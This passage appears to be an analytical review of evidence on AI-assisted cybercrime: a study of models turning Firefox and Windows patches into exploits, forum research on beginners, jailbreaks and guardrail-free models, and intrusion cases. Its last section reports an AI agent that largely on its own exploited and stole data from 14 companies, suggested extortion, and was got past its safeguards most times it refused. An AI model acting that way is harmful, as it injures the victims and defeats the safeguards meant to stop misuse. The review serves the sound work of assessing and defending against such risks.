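The model received the old and new versions of the affected file, a decompiled copy of the old one, a list of the functions that had changed, Microsoft's public debugging information and the advisory. It could test its code on an unpatched Windows machine. To check a result, the researchers ran the model's code from an ordinary account on a fresh machine and recorded whether Windows crashed or the account gained full control. Another AI model checked for cheating, such as tampering with the test or using a different flaw.

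| Successes | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proof of concept | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: full control | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits that gained full control cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 completed several parts of an exploit but could not combine them.

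On both targets, Mythos Preview was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at triggering a flaw but much better at turning it into an exploit. Tests that count only crashes, such as CyberGym, would miss most of that difference.

The sample was only 21 flaws, so the success rate for similar Windows patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 62%. Anthropic also tested its own models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

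### Does this need "no specialized expertise"?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and with "no specialized expertise". Their figures don't quite support that time and cost. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700. The reported times also count only the fastest successful attempt on each flaw and assume that work on all the flaws starts at the same time, so someone working through them one by one would need much longer.

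Microsoft's monthly releases have also grown. *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that about 250 of the flaws fixed in July allowed privilege escalation. At the study's average cost and success rate, attempting to exploit all 250 would cost about $187,000 and produce about 95 working exploits, at about $2,000 each. This is a crude extrapolation, since many of the 250 were probably outside the kernel. But an attacker may need only one exploit, and many criminals can afford $2,000.

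The claim about expertise is harder to assess because no novice took part. Experts built the test setup, some of which came from Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla. For Windows, they gave the model the correct file, so it could skip the first step on Dahan's list. They also decompiled the file, prepared the comparison, and wrote scripts to run the model's code on the test machine. An automatic check then showed whether the result was real. A novice would have to do all this or find someone else's setup.

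Creating a working setup may not be very difficult. An agent like the one in RAND's retest could probably install a decompiler and arrange much of the rest, or someone could publish a complete setup, as Ullah and colleagues did. So the claim is plausible for a person who already has a working setup, but the study doesn't show that a beginner could create one or recognise a false success.

Access was another barrier. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Xiao and colleagues turned off the safeguards on the public models they tested, so a member of the public using Opus 4.8 in June 2026 would probably have done worse than they did. These barriers have since weakened because anyone can now download capable models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although AISI did not test that model on patches.

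The study therefore measures what the models could do, not how much they would help an attacker. In a trial with novices, hardly anyone would succeed without AI, so even a 10% success rate with AI would be a clear gain.

### The parts of an attack outside the test

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run code on the victim's machine. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own. In the complete browser, an attacker would usually need another flaw to escape the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

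These omissions matter more for beginners than for organised criminals. A ransomware group that already has a foothold in a company may need only the privilege-escalation exploit, while a beginner with the same exploit still has to get onto the machine. The study may therefore be stronger evidence that AI helps established criminals than that it creates new ones.

The results may also not apply to other types of flaw. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Mandiant, explains that agents do well when a crash confirms that they have triggered a flaw, as in browsers and operating systems. They do less well when a program checks permissions incorrectly or breaks an unwritten business rule, because nothing crashes and the agent can't easily tell a false lead from a badly designed test.

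Many important real flaws are of this less obvious kind. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* lists the three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. One was a failure to check permissions, another was a failure to check identity, and the third was unsafe handling of incoming data. None was the kind of memory error that a crash usually confirms.

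But flaws of this kind can also be easy to exploit by hand. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* contrasts two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited an identity-checking flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite public exploits and immediate attention, because the attack was more complicated. AI could make the biggest difference with flaws like Fortinet's, where lack of skill has delayed attackers most.

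### How quickly users install patches

The first Firefox exploit took under an hour, but even well-managed organisations take days to install an update. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, as an example of relatively fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first devices received the update.

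Other companies are slower to install updates. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. Firefox users update quickly once a release is available, but the median wait between the public code change and the release was 19 days for the 18 fixes in the study.

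Suppose a company patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 14 days, slightly faster than the businesses in that sample. If an exploit appears 30 days after the patch is released, 23% of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 95% if it appears after one day.

| Exploit appears | Time to patch half the remaining machines | Still vulnerable at that point | Average further exposure, across all machines |
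|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 14 days | 23% | 4.6 days |
| Day 1 | 14 days | 95% | 19.2 days |
| Day 1 | 7 days | 91% | 9.1 days |
| Day 1 | 4 days | 84% | 4.9 days |

The earlier exploit quadruples the average exposure. Patching twice as fast offsets only part of the increase. The company would have to patch half its remaining unpatched machines every four days to get back to roughly the original exposure.

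Exposure doesn't mean an attack will happen. Criminals ignore most flaws, and a privilege-escalation flaw is dangerous only if someone gets onto the machine in another way. But the model shows why a delay that was tolerable when exploits took a month to write becomes much riskier when they take a day.

### The meaning of minus seven days

A widely quoted Mandiant statistic seems to show the patch gap vanishing. Mean time-to-exploit is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch.

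The average is negative because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Patch diffing can't explain those exploits, because there was no patch to study. Zero-days have long made up most of the flaws in this statistic. Of the 138 in Mandiant's data for 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 were N-days.

An invented example shows why the average is difficult to interpret. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, seven of them 14 days before the patch and three of them 30 days after it:

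mean = (7 × −14 + 3 × 30) / 10 = −0.8 days

If AI cut the delay for the three N-days from 30 days to 10, the mean would fall to −6.8 days. It would fall by about the same amount, to −7.1 days, if the N-days didn't change and attackers started using the zero-days 23 days before the patch instead of 14. Someone who saw only the mean couldn't tell whether attackers were diffing patches faster or using zero-days earlier.

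The decline also began long before models could build exploits. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 for 2020 to early 2021, and 32 for 2021 to 2022. The share of zero-days hardly changed between the last two periods, so it doesn't explain the drop from 44 to 32 days. The average fell to five days in 2023, when the zero-day share rose to 70%, and to minus one in 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

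Figures for N-days alone would be a better measure of patch diffing. CPO Magazine reports that in 2023, attackers exploited 12% of N-days within one day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. For Mandiant's 41 N-days, that is about five flaws in the first day and 12 in the first week. These shares were higher than in earlier years, so attackers were already getting faster. If AI is now speeding up patch diffing, attackers should start to exploit within a week some of the flaws that used to take them more than a month, especially the complicated ones. That shift would still be indirect evidence, since the figures include only flaws known to have been exploited and don't show how attackers built their exploits.

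### Faster releases

The most direct response is to release and install fixes sooner. Mozilla now publishes small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which should shorten the time between a fix appearing in the source code and becoming available to users. Adobe has moved to two releases a month, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

Microsoft has kept its monthly patch schedule. In May, before Anthropic published its study, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) acknowledged that people can now analyse patches faster and told customers to expect more urgent updates between the monthly ones. In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) recommended moving from fixed patching dates to a more continuous process. It promoted hotpatching, which removes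 a common reason for delay by installing a fix without restarting the machine.

Faster patching is difficult when there are so many more patches to install. Microsoft's fixes rose from about 570 in July to about 972 in September, and iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* reports more than 1,400 in October. In *Microsoft's Patching*, Schneier (2026) attributes the increase to AI-powered searches for flaws and considers it a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

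As Schneier says, finding and fixing a flaw first helps defenders, but users benefit only once they install the fix. Until then, the patch may reveal a flaw that no attacker knew about. Large releases can make patch diffing harder, however. PatchDiff-AI chose the wrong function in the update with 3,791 changes, and gave nearly identical explanations for several similar flaws that Microsoft had fixed together. Better models will probably have less trouble with large releases, but administrators will still have to test and install all the updates.

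Updates still need testing, because a faulty one can disable the systems it should protect. Some devices also can't be updated quickly. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial controls, which may have fixed maintenance dates or depend on the manufacturer for new software. Isolating these devices from the rest of the network may help more than releasing updates faster.

### Better priorities and fewer flaws

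To help administrators set priorities, Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the study's 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of them and gained full control with one rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to recalibrate the ratings, which assume that human researchers are doing the work.

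The 13 crashes are weaker evidence against the ratings than they appear, because a crash isn't an exploit. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many of the eight full exploits involved flaws with low ratings. Still, one successful exploit of a flaw rated unlikely to be exploited is a good reason to test the ratings against current models.

Czarniak proposes a scoring system that already takes AI into account. An organisation scores each flaw's severity, the importance of the affected machine and the threat from attackers, each from 0 to 100. In one suggested weighting:

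priority = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × machine + 0.4 × threat

The threat score is 25 for a theoretical and very complex exploit, but 75 if AI agents can easily exploit that type of flaw. For a flaw with a severity of 78 on an unimportant internal machine scored at 25, the higher threat score raises the priority from about 36 to 56. The method works only if most flaws keep a lower threat score. If AI makes hundreds of flaws a month easy to exploit, the threat score will no longer help administrators rank them, and they will have to rely more on which machines matter most.

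Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the number of exploitable flaws a more durable approach. Developers can rewrite important components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent many of the memory errors in the study. Protections built into processors and operating systems can also block whole classes of exploit. But rewriting old software takes years, and a memory-safe program can still let someone in without checking their identity.

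## What cybercrime forums show about beginners and AI

Anthropic's patch tests used an expert setup, so they don't show whether untrained criminals benefit from AI. Criminals' own discussions are one of the few places to look for evidence of that. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions from the release of ChatGPT to July 2026 on cybercrime forums, where people trade tools, ask for help and chat. They found very little sign that AI had made beginners more capable. This is the strongest evidence so far against a large effect, although it records what people wrote rather than what they could do.

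### How the study worked

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, for AI-related words. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because the word list included "model" and "prompt" and a single matching post brought in the whole thread.

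Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from threads that software had grouped by topic. An AI model picked the remaining 2,603 as likely to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

AI picked about 81% of the threads that the researchers read closely. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads give a misleading picture on their own, because they are longer and much more focused on AI coding than typical threads. But this bias makes the result about beginners more convincing, because the researchers looked hardest where success stories should have been most common and still found few. The other 600 threads alone would be much weaker evidence. Even if none of them described a beginner's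 success, such stories could still appear in as many as about 0.5% of the 97,895 threads, or roughly 490.

### Beginners, coders and ready-made scripts

Up to the end of 2025, chatbots mostly replaced the search engines, error checking and cheatsheets that programmers already used. One forum user had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the success stories also involved ordinary programming for a legal job or a hobby. People who could already code reported saving time, though they spent some of it checking the results.

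Beginners had more trouble with chatbots. Forum users argued that someone who didn't understand code couldn't tell which part had broken or explain the problem well enough for the chatbot to fix it. Experiments on prior skill suggest the same for harder tasks. Beginners also had an easier option, since the forums were full of scripts that others had written and tested. When one user posted an AI-assisted recipe for hiding malware from antivirus software, a more experienced member joked that a security analyst would need only an hour a day to deal with such work.

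Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of AI finding a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving attack code. They saw AI have more effect in businesses that need little hacking, such as filling search results with spam, running social media bots, and romance scams. These were already heavily automated, and people still spent a lot of time editing the output and avoiding detection.

### "Dark AI" and guardrails

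Sellers on the forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime and free of guardrails. WormGPT is the best known. Threads about these products were mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Reviews often called the tools not particularly useful, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that any beginner had learned from one or used one to build a working tool. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product shut it down and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

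An independent study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after examining 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Fifty of the threads discussed a total of 27 criminal AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. A significant share of the products proved to be of low value or outright scams. The security vendor ThreatDown traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active malicious AI tools in 2026 and found that they run on models rented from mainstream providers. A buyer may therefore get little more than a mainstream chatbot with some of its guardrails bypassed.

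Interest in dark AI fell after early 2024, and forum users turned to "jailbreaks", ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its guardrails. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks for downloadable models kept working, but those models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough difficulty and cost to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people get around them.

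That conclusion fits the RAND trial, in which refusals slowed participants down, but the conclusion rests on complaints, with no comparison group of criminals who had unrestricted models of the same quality. Hughes and colleagues suggest that prices would be a better measure. In 2023, one forum seller charged a dollar a picture to make fake nude images of real women. If guardrails make such images harder to produce, the price should rise, so tracking it would give a rough indication of how well the guardrails work.

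If guardrail refusals were part of the reason beginners got so little from AI, their lack of success is weaker evidence of what the models could have taught them.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which raised the number of matching threads to 175,290. They report the new period separately. If they collected the forums in the same way throughout, matching threads appeared about four times as often in the last seven months as in the previous three years. They read only 575 threads closely for the new period, so the evidence is more limited.

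From January, vibe coding with Anthropic's Claude spread widely on the forums, at about the same time as in the legal software industry. People used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and less for attack code. Newcomers often complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced finished AI-assisted projects, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. People used agents mostly to automate dull administrative work and run bots.

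The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, announced the study under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The headline fits 2023 to 2025 better than 2026, when AI coding became normal on many of the forums. The expected benefit to beginners, however, did not appear.

The newcomers' complaints are evidence that beginners still needed skills they didn't have. But each complaint also came from someone who had started trying, and a beginner who got a tool working had less reason to post. Of the four factors that determine expected damage, AI may have increased the number of attackers and attempts while the success rate stayed low. The forum data can't show whether this happened, because Hughes and colleagues didn't count how many newcomers tried or how many succeeded.

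Recruitment advertisements are better evidence that AI still took skill to use, because few people would pay a specialist to do what any beginner could. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026, more forum users had offered to hire or work with specialists who could apply AI for them, including prompt engineers.

AI might also push people into cybercrime who already have the skills for it. Forum users increasingly worried about losing programming work, and reported falling prices and less freelance work in 2026. Hughes and colleagues suggest that unemployment among skilled developers could become AI's most important effect on cybercrime. This is speculative, since the posts show that people are worried about work but don't show programmers turning from legal work to crime.

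### Cheap services had already lowered the barrier

The first reason Hughes and colleagues give for why beginners gained so little is that beginners could already pay someone else to run an attack. In the 1980s, people who broke into computers usually built their own tools. Later, skilled people sold tools that were hard to use, which created a second business in helping customers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the results, a model called cybercrime-as-a-service. The customer pays and picks a target without ever seeing the code.

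"Booters" are websites that charge a fee to knock another site offline by flooding it with traffic. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes them as cheap and easy to use. Police seized about 60 of their domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023, after earlier takedowns had only short-lived effects.

Beginners can already buy cheap services like this, so the benefit of AI depends on how it compares with those services as well as with working alone. As an invented example, suppose a beginner would succeed at a certain attack 5% of the time alone, 30% with a chatbot, and 60% by renting a service. The chatbot adds 25 percentage points compared with working alone, but nothing compared with renting the service, which was already available. The sellers' customer support also provided interactive help long before chatbots, with a person answering questions.

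The services argument is strongest for standard attacks that many customers want. Someone who wants to break into one particular company may not find a service that does it, and renting one takes money and some trust in a criminal seller. RAND's agent was also so cheap to run that AI may now compete with services on price, at least against undefended systems. The argument therefore explains the weak effect of the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 better than it predicts what agents will do.

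AI could also improve the services themselves, which would help beginners even if they never used a model directly. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person runs a nearly autonomous "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box". In their milder scenario, "vibercrime", AI lowers the barrier somewhat, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. They found elements of both scenarios, but nothing close to a full Stand-Alone Complex.

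### Company and status

Their other explanation is social. Criminologists have long argued that people learn crime from others. According to Dupont and colleagues' summary of social learning theory, people are more likely to offend if they mix with others who offend and approve of it, and if they expect more reward than punishment. A hacking forum gives newcomers company, a shared identity and a chance to earn respect, as well as technical advice.

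A chatbot can explain an exploit, but it can't give a newcomer a reputation among other hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum members didn't want chatbots to replace people. When forum owners added AI-written content, some members objected, and one wrote that they came "for human interaction". The long threads about dark AI seem to have been partly entertainment, letting newcomers enjoy a shared interest in hacking. Skill also still brought status, and in 2026 members of coding forums looked for signs of AI-written code and treated its use as a breach of their values.

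This is a plausible account of the people on forums, but people who join forums probably care more about companionship than other potential attackers do. Someone with a grudge against a former employer, for example, may want only the result.

Forums are also a poor place to learn. *Private forums increase transmission of knowledge by malicious actors*, a post by Flare, a company that monitors such sites, reports that only 8% of threads on public forums resolved the question that began them. A chatbot answers at once and doesn't mock anyone for asking. A beginner could easily get technical help from a chatbot and still use forums to socialize.

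The social barrier therefore affects how many people take up cybercrime more than how well they do once they start. Even its effect on uptake may be weaker than the theory implies, since novices' early gains in the RAND trial may have come partly from the chatbot's encouragement.

### Would successful users have said so?

People who benefit from AI may keep quiet about it because they fear the police or want to keep an advantage over competitors. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may share common knowledge but hold back what is most valuable.

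Older data give some idea of how discreet forum users are. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, studied a leaked copy of the forum nulled.io covering January 2015 to May 2016. They used an AI model to sort the opening posts of about 121,000 threads, and classed about a quarter as openly criminal. They report that over two-thirds of the people who started threads never disclosed a crime in an opening post, but also that more than a third did at least once. These figures can't both be exactly right, but it seems that a majority never did. Some of them probably had no crime to disclose, and admitting that a chatbot helped with a script is less risky than admitting a crime.

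Hughes and colleagues reply that forum users would have advertised real gains. AI was fashionable, so anyone with a reliable method could have won respect by sharing it or made money by selling it. In the past, useful techniques on these forums led to guides, tools and paid services. Where AI did make a difference, in spam and bots, users discussed it at length. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont agrees that sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI, because it gives them a competitive advantage. He adds that advertising a tool doesn't mean people are using it.

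The lack of success stories is weaker evidence against a large effect if successful beginners tend to keep quiet. Suppose someone starts out thinking AI is equally likely to help beginners a lot or hardly at all. Suppose also that researchers would find clear success stories 80% of the time if AI helps a lot, and misleading ones 10% of the time if it hardly helps. Finding none then lowers the probability of a large effect from 50% to about 18%. If successful beginners are more secretive, and researchers would find their stories only 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 40%.

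Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined. They interpret the decline as a sign that the methods had begun to work and users no longer needed advice. But a burst of shared strategies and reported successes came before the decline, and the researchers saw no such burst among beginners learning to hack.

By spring 2026, some of the advertising they expected had appeared. Sophos describes a tool on sale in April that supposedly generates malware, and an established attack program that its seller had connected to Claude. Sophos had not checked the claims, and thought the connection to Claude mainly added convenience and automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that in June, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described an "explosion" of AI-powered tools on underground markets. The evidence that sellers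 are advertising such tools is therefore stronger than it was in 2025, but security vendors have a commercial interest in such warnings, and more tools on sale doesn't mean that they work for beginners.

### People and months outside the data

Someone who learns from a chatbot may never need a forum, and so would not appear in any of these studies. This objection is harder to answer than secrecy, because the more AI replaced forums as a teacher, the less evidence of it they would contain. Forums may be losing importance anyway. *Computational criminology*, a Cambridge thesis, traces one large cybercrime forum from growth to gradual decline, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. They argue that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have spread back to the forums, which are still large and active. That seems likely for a method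 people can sell, but less likely for something a beginner does alone with an agent.

Their data also leave out invitation-only groups. Dupont and colleagues covered some forums that vet their members, and found that AI use there was still largely experimental in early 2025. One participant thought that AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge. Another, who already had some experience, feared that AI "democratises crime".

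Forum users also rarely mentioned AI in communities about exploiting bank accounts and laundering money. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. Of about 373,000 posts and comments between 2018 and January 2026, only 0.30% contained one, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The bank account and money laundering communities produced eight mentions in total, compared with the roughly 185 expected if they had mentioned AI as often as the hacking community did. Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI was of little use there, had yet to catch on, or was something people preferred not to discuss.

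The forum data go no later than 10 July 2026. RAND had published its agent test by then, but forum users had had little time to respond to it. Some people with little training are known to have carried out intrusions using agents, but these cases don't show how many beginners have tried.

The finding about guardrails may have become outdated fastest. Forum users used to complain that the models they could download and run without restrictions were much worse than the commercial ones. Downloadable models have since become much more capable, as AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. In July, ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers labelled as free of guardrails. A beginner using one of these models would still need hardware that can run it, but wouldn't have to keep looking for new jailbreaks.

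## Intrusions attributed to people with little training

The cybercrime forums had almost no successful beginners, but police, AI companies and security researchers have described a few elsewhere. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to examine: a Japanese teenager who cancelled thousands of streaming accounts, a ransomware seller in the UK, an attacker who got into hundreds of firewalls, and an amateur who breached 14 companies. Only the last case is good evidence that AI did most of the work that normally requires a skilled attacker.

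Judging such a case requires knowing what the person could already do, what the model contributed, whether a ready-made tool could have done the same, and who reported it.

### A boy who could already program

On 4 November 2025, someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service. Tokyo police later arrested a 15-year-old, who has admitted it. According to the police account in Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026), he sent false information to the company's server between 5 p.m. and 8:46 p.m. That is about 207 cancellations a minute. When the company blocked him, he changed his internet address about 30 times to continue.

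In Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco anime streaming* (2026), the police describe a more capable suspect than the full headline's phrase "ChatGPT-generated malware" suggests. They say he started to learn programming in about the fourth grade, at nine or ten, and found the flaw himself by analysing the service's network traffic. They don't credit ChatGPT with any part of that discovery.

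Accounts of ChatGPT's contribution vary. Jiji Press reports that the boy used it to create the malicious program, while The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that he used it to automate the attack. Hiru News (2026), a Sri Lankan outlet, quotes him as saying that he wrote the cancellation code himself, but it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language. The Saudi newspaper Okaz gives a similar account. Both outlets are far from the original source, but their accounts fit what the police said about his skills.

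If the boy's version of events is right, the AI helped through conversation, by speeding up an attack he could already carry out. That would have increased the damage from a successful attack but left the chance of success about the same. For example, if his own code had been ten times slower, he would have cancelled about 4,700 accounts in the same time.

The OECD nevertheless includes the attack in its monitor of AI incidents because ChatGPT was used to develop the program (*AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected*, 2026). Including attacks on that basis is reasonable for a list of incidents, but it means that a growing list wouldn't show that attackers need less skill.

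The reports also disagree on smaller points. Some describe the accounts as deleted, while Jiji Press describes the subscriptions as cancelled. Automaton dates the arrest to June 2026, and most others date it to 6 July. TechNews' *AI 犯罪年齡下探！日本 15 歲少年用 ChatGPT 寫惡意程式,強制 4.6 萬人自動退會萬代串流會員* (2026) may explain the different dates. It reports that the police announced a second arrest of the same boy on 6 July.

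### A ransomware seller who seemed to depend on Claude

The ransomware seller is more likely to have lacked the skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in the UK who had used Claude to develop and sell ransomware since at least January. The seller advertised on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200.

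Anthropic writes that the seller appeared unable to build the complex parts or fix problems without AI. It doesn't say how it reached this judgement, but it probably relied on the seller's conversations with Claude. These are fairly good evidence, because people who can't program tend to reveal it by asking basic questions. But Anthropic couldn't see what the seller did away from Claude, and people often ask a model to write code they could write themselves.

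Anthropic hedges its main finding with words such as "apparent" and "seemingly", but drops them when it discusses the implications and concludes that AI "has effectively removed this barrier". Its label for the case, "no-code malware", does not show how skilled a developer is, because Anthropic uses the same label in the report for a Russian-speaking developer who knew well how Windows works and used Claude mainly to write the code.

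Claude seems to have written code at the seller's request, which is closer to a conversation than to an agent acting alone. Anthropic says the product improved in stages as the seller kept directing Claude, and doesn't report that Claude attacked anyone. Another criminal in the report used an agent, Claude Code, to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. That person gave the agent a file of preferred attack methods, so they probably weren't a beginner.

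Anthropic's analysis found the ransomware capable, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this, and the report mentions no buyer, no victim and no attack that used it. The case shows that someone who seemed unable to write ransomware could produce it and offer it for sale. It is unknown whether the ransomware would have worked against a company.

Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) describes a similar case in Japan. Around March 2023, a man from Kawasaki who had never worked in IT created code for a program that would encrypt files and demand cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said he used an unofficial version of ChatGPT, and he told investigators he had wanted to make easy money. In October 2024, a Japanese court gave him a three-year suspended sentence.

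This conviction is useful support for Anthropic's account because the evidence came from prosecutors rather than an AI company. But the offence was creating the program, so the conviction doesn't show that the program could have harmed anyone. And although the man had never worked in IT, he may have taught himself to program, as the boy in the Bandai case did.

### Hundreds of firewalls with weak passwords

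AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A FortiGate is a firewall, which controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through administrators' login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with only a weak password to protect them, and didn't use any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

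Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, which is more than a complete beginner can do. But they couldn't work out why an exploit had failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts, draw up attack plans and suggest commands. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. Amazon describes AI being used for planning, programming and advice, and does not describe an agent carrying out attacks by itself. By that account, the help resembled what participants had in the RAND trial.

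Here too, the attacker did well at easy steps and badly at hard ones. According to the attacker's notes, attempts repeatedly failed because the target was patched, the necessary service was unreachable or the flaw didn't apply. The attacker concluded in the notes that one victim's important machines were "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such networks and moved to weaker ones.

Even so, some of the damage was serious. In several organisations the attacker stole the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often disable before using ransomware, though Amazon doesn't report any ransomware being used.

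The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several, so fewer than 600 organisations were affected. It also doesn't show how many networks were taken over, because getting into a firewall is only the first step. The Hacker News (2026) takes the figure from Amazon's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Amazon had good evidence, because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. It inferred that AI had written much of the code partly from the code's style, such as comments that merely repeated function names. Readers have reason to be cautious about Amazon's broader claims, because it sells security services and recommends several at the end of the post, but the post is unusually frank about how often the attacker failed.

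### Fourteen companies and a résumé

The amateur who breached 14 companies left an even fuller record. He had installed his AI agents on someone else's server. The owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is based on more than 1,000 recorded sessions, which include what he typed and the agents' actions and written reasoning.

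Most of the work went through Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker preferred to give vague orders of a few words. In many cases the agent then examined the target's exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected data. The attacker chose the targets and told the agent to continue, but the agent acted largely alone.

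OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill the attacker appeared to lack. That is probably right, but vague orders are weaker evidence of low skill than they seem, because an expert in a hurry might type the same few words to an agent that can work out the rest. The attacker's response when the agent got stuck would be better evidence of his skill.

The attacker also had some skill. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer whose server someone compromised on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, the whole installation was on a server that the attacker controlled. He had stored several other stolen copies, so taking over other people's agents seems to have been routine for him. According to OALABS, Claude also helped with the developer's case, so it's hard to tell how much he could have done alone.

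He made basic mistakes. He asked Claude to improve his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia.

He may not have earned anything either, even though the agent estimated what the stolen data was worth, ranked the victims by value and eventually suggested ways to profit, including extortion. The logs contain no confirmation that he sold any data or stole any money.

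Guardrails did little to stop him. In over 1,000 sessions, Claude blocked him nine times and Codex once, mostly when he asked about making money, and he got past most of the blocks. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old when OALABS published. Opus 4.5 is older than the models that solved all of RAND's challenges, so the agent he used to break into real companies was probably weaker than the one in the retest.

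OALABS is the most convincing of the four sources because it had complete logs and doesn't sell an AI model. It also reported evidence that an agent helped an amateur a great deal, even though this makes its own argument against stricter guardrails harder to defend.

### What ready-made tools could have done

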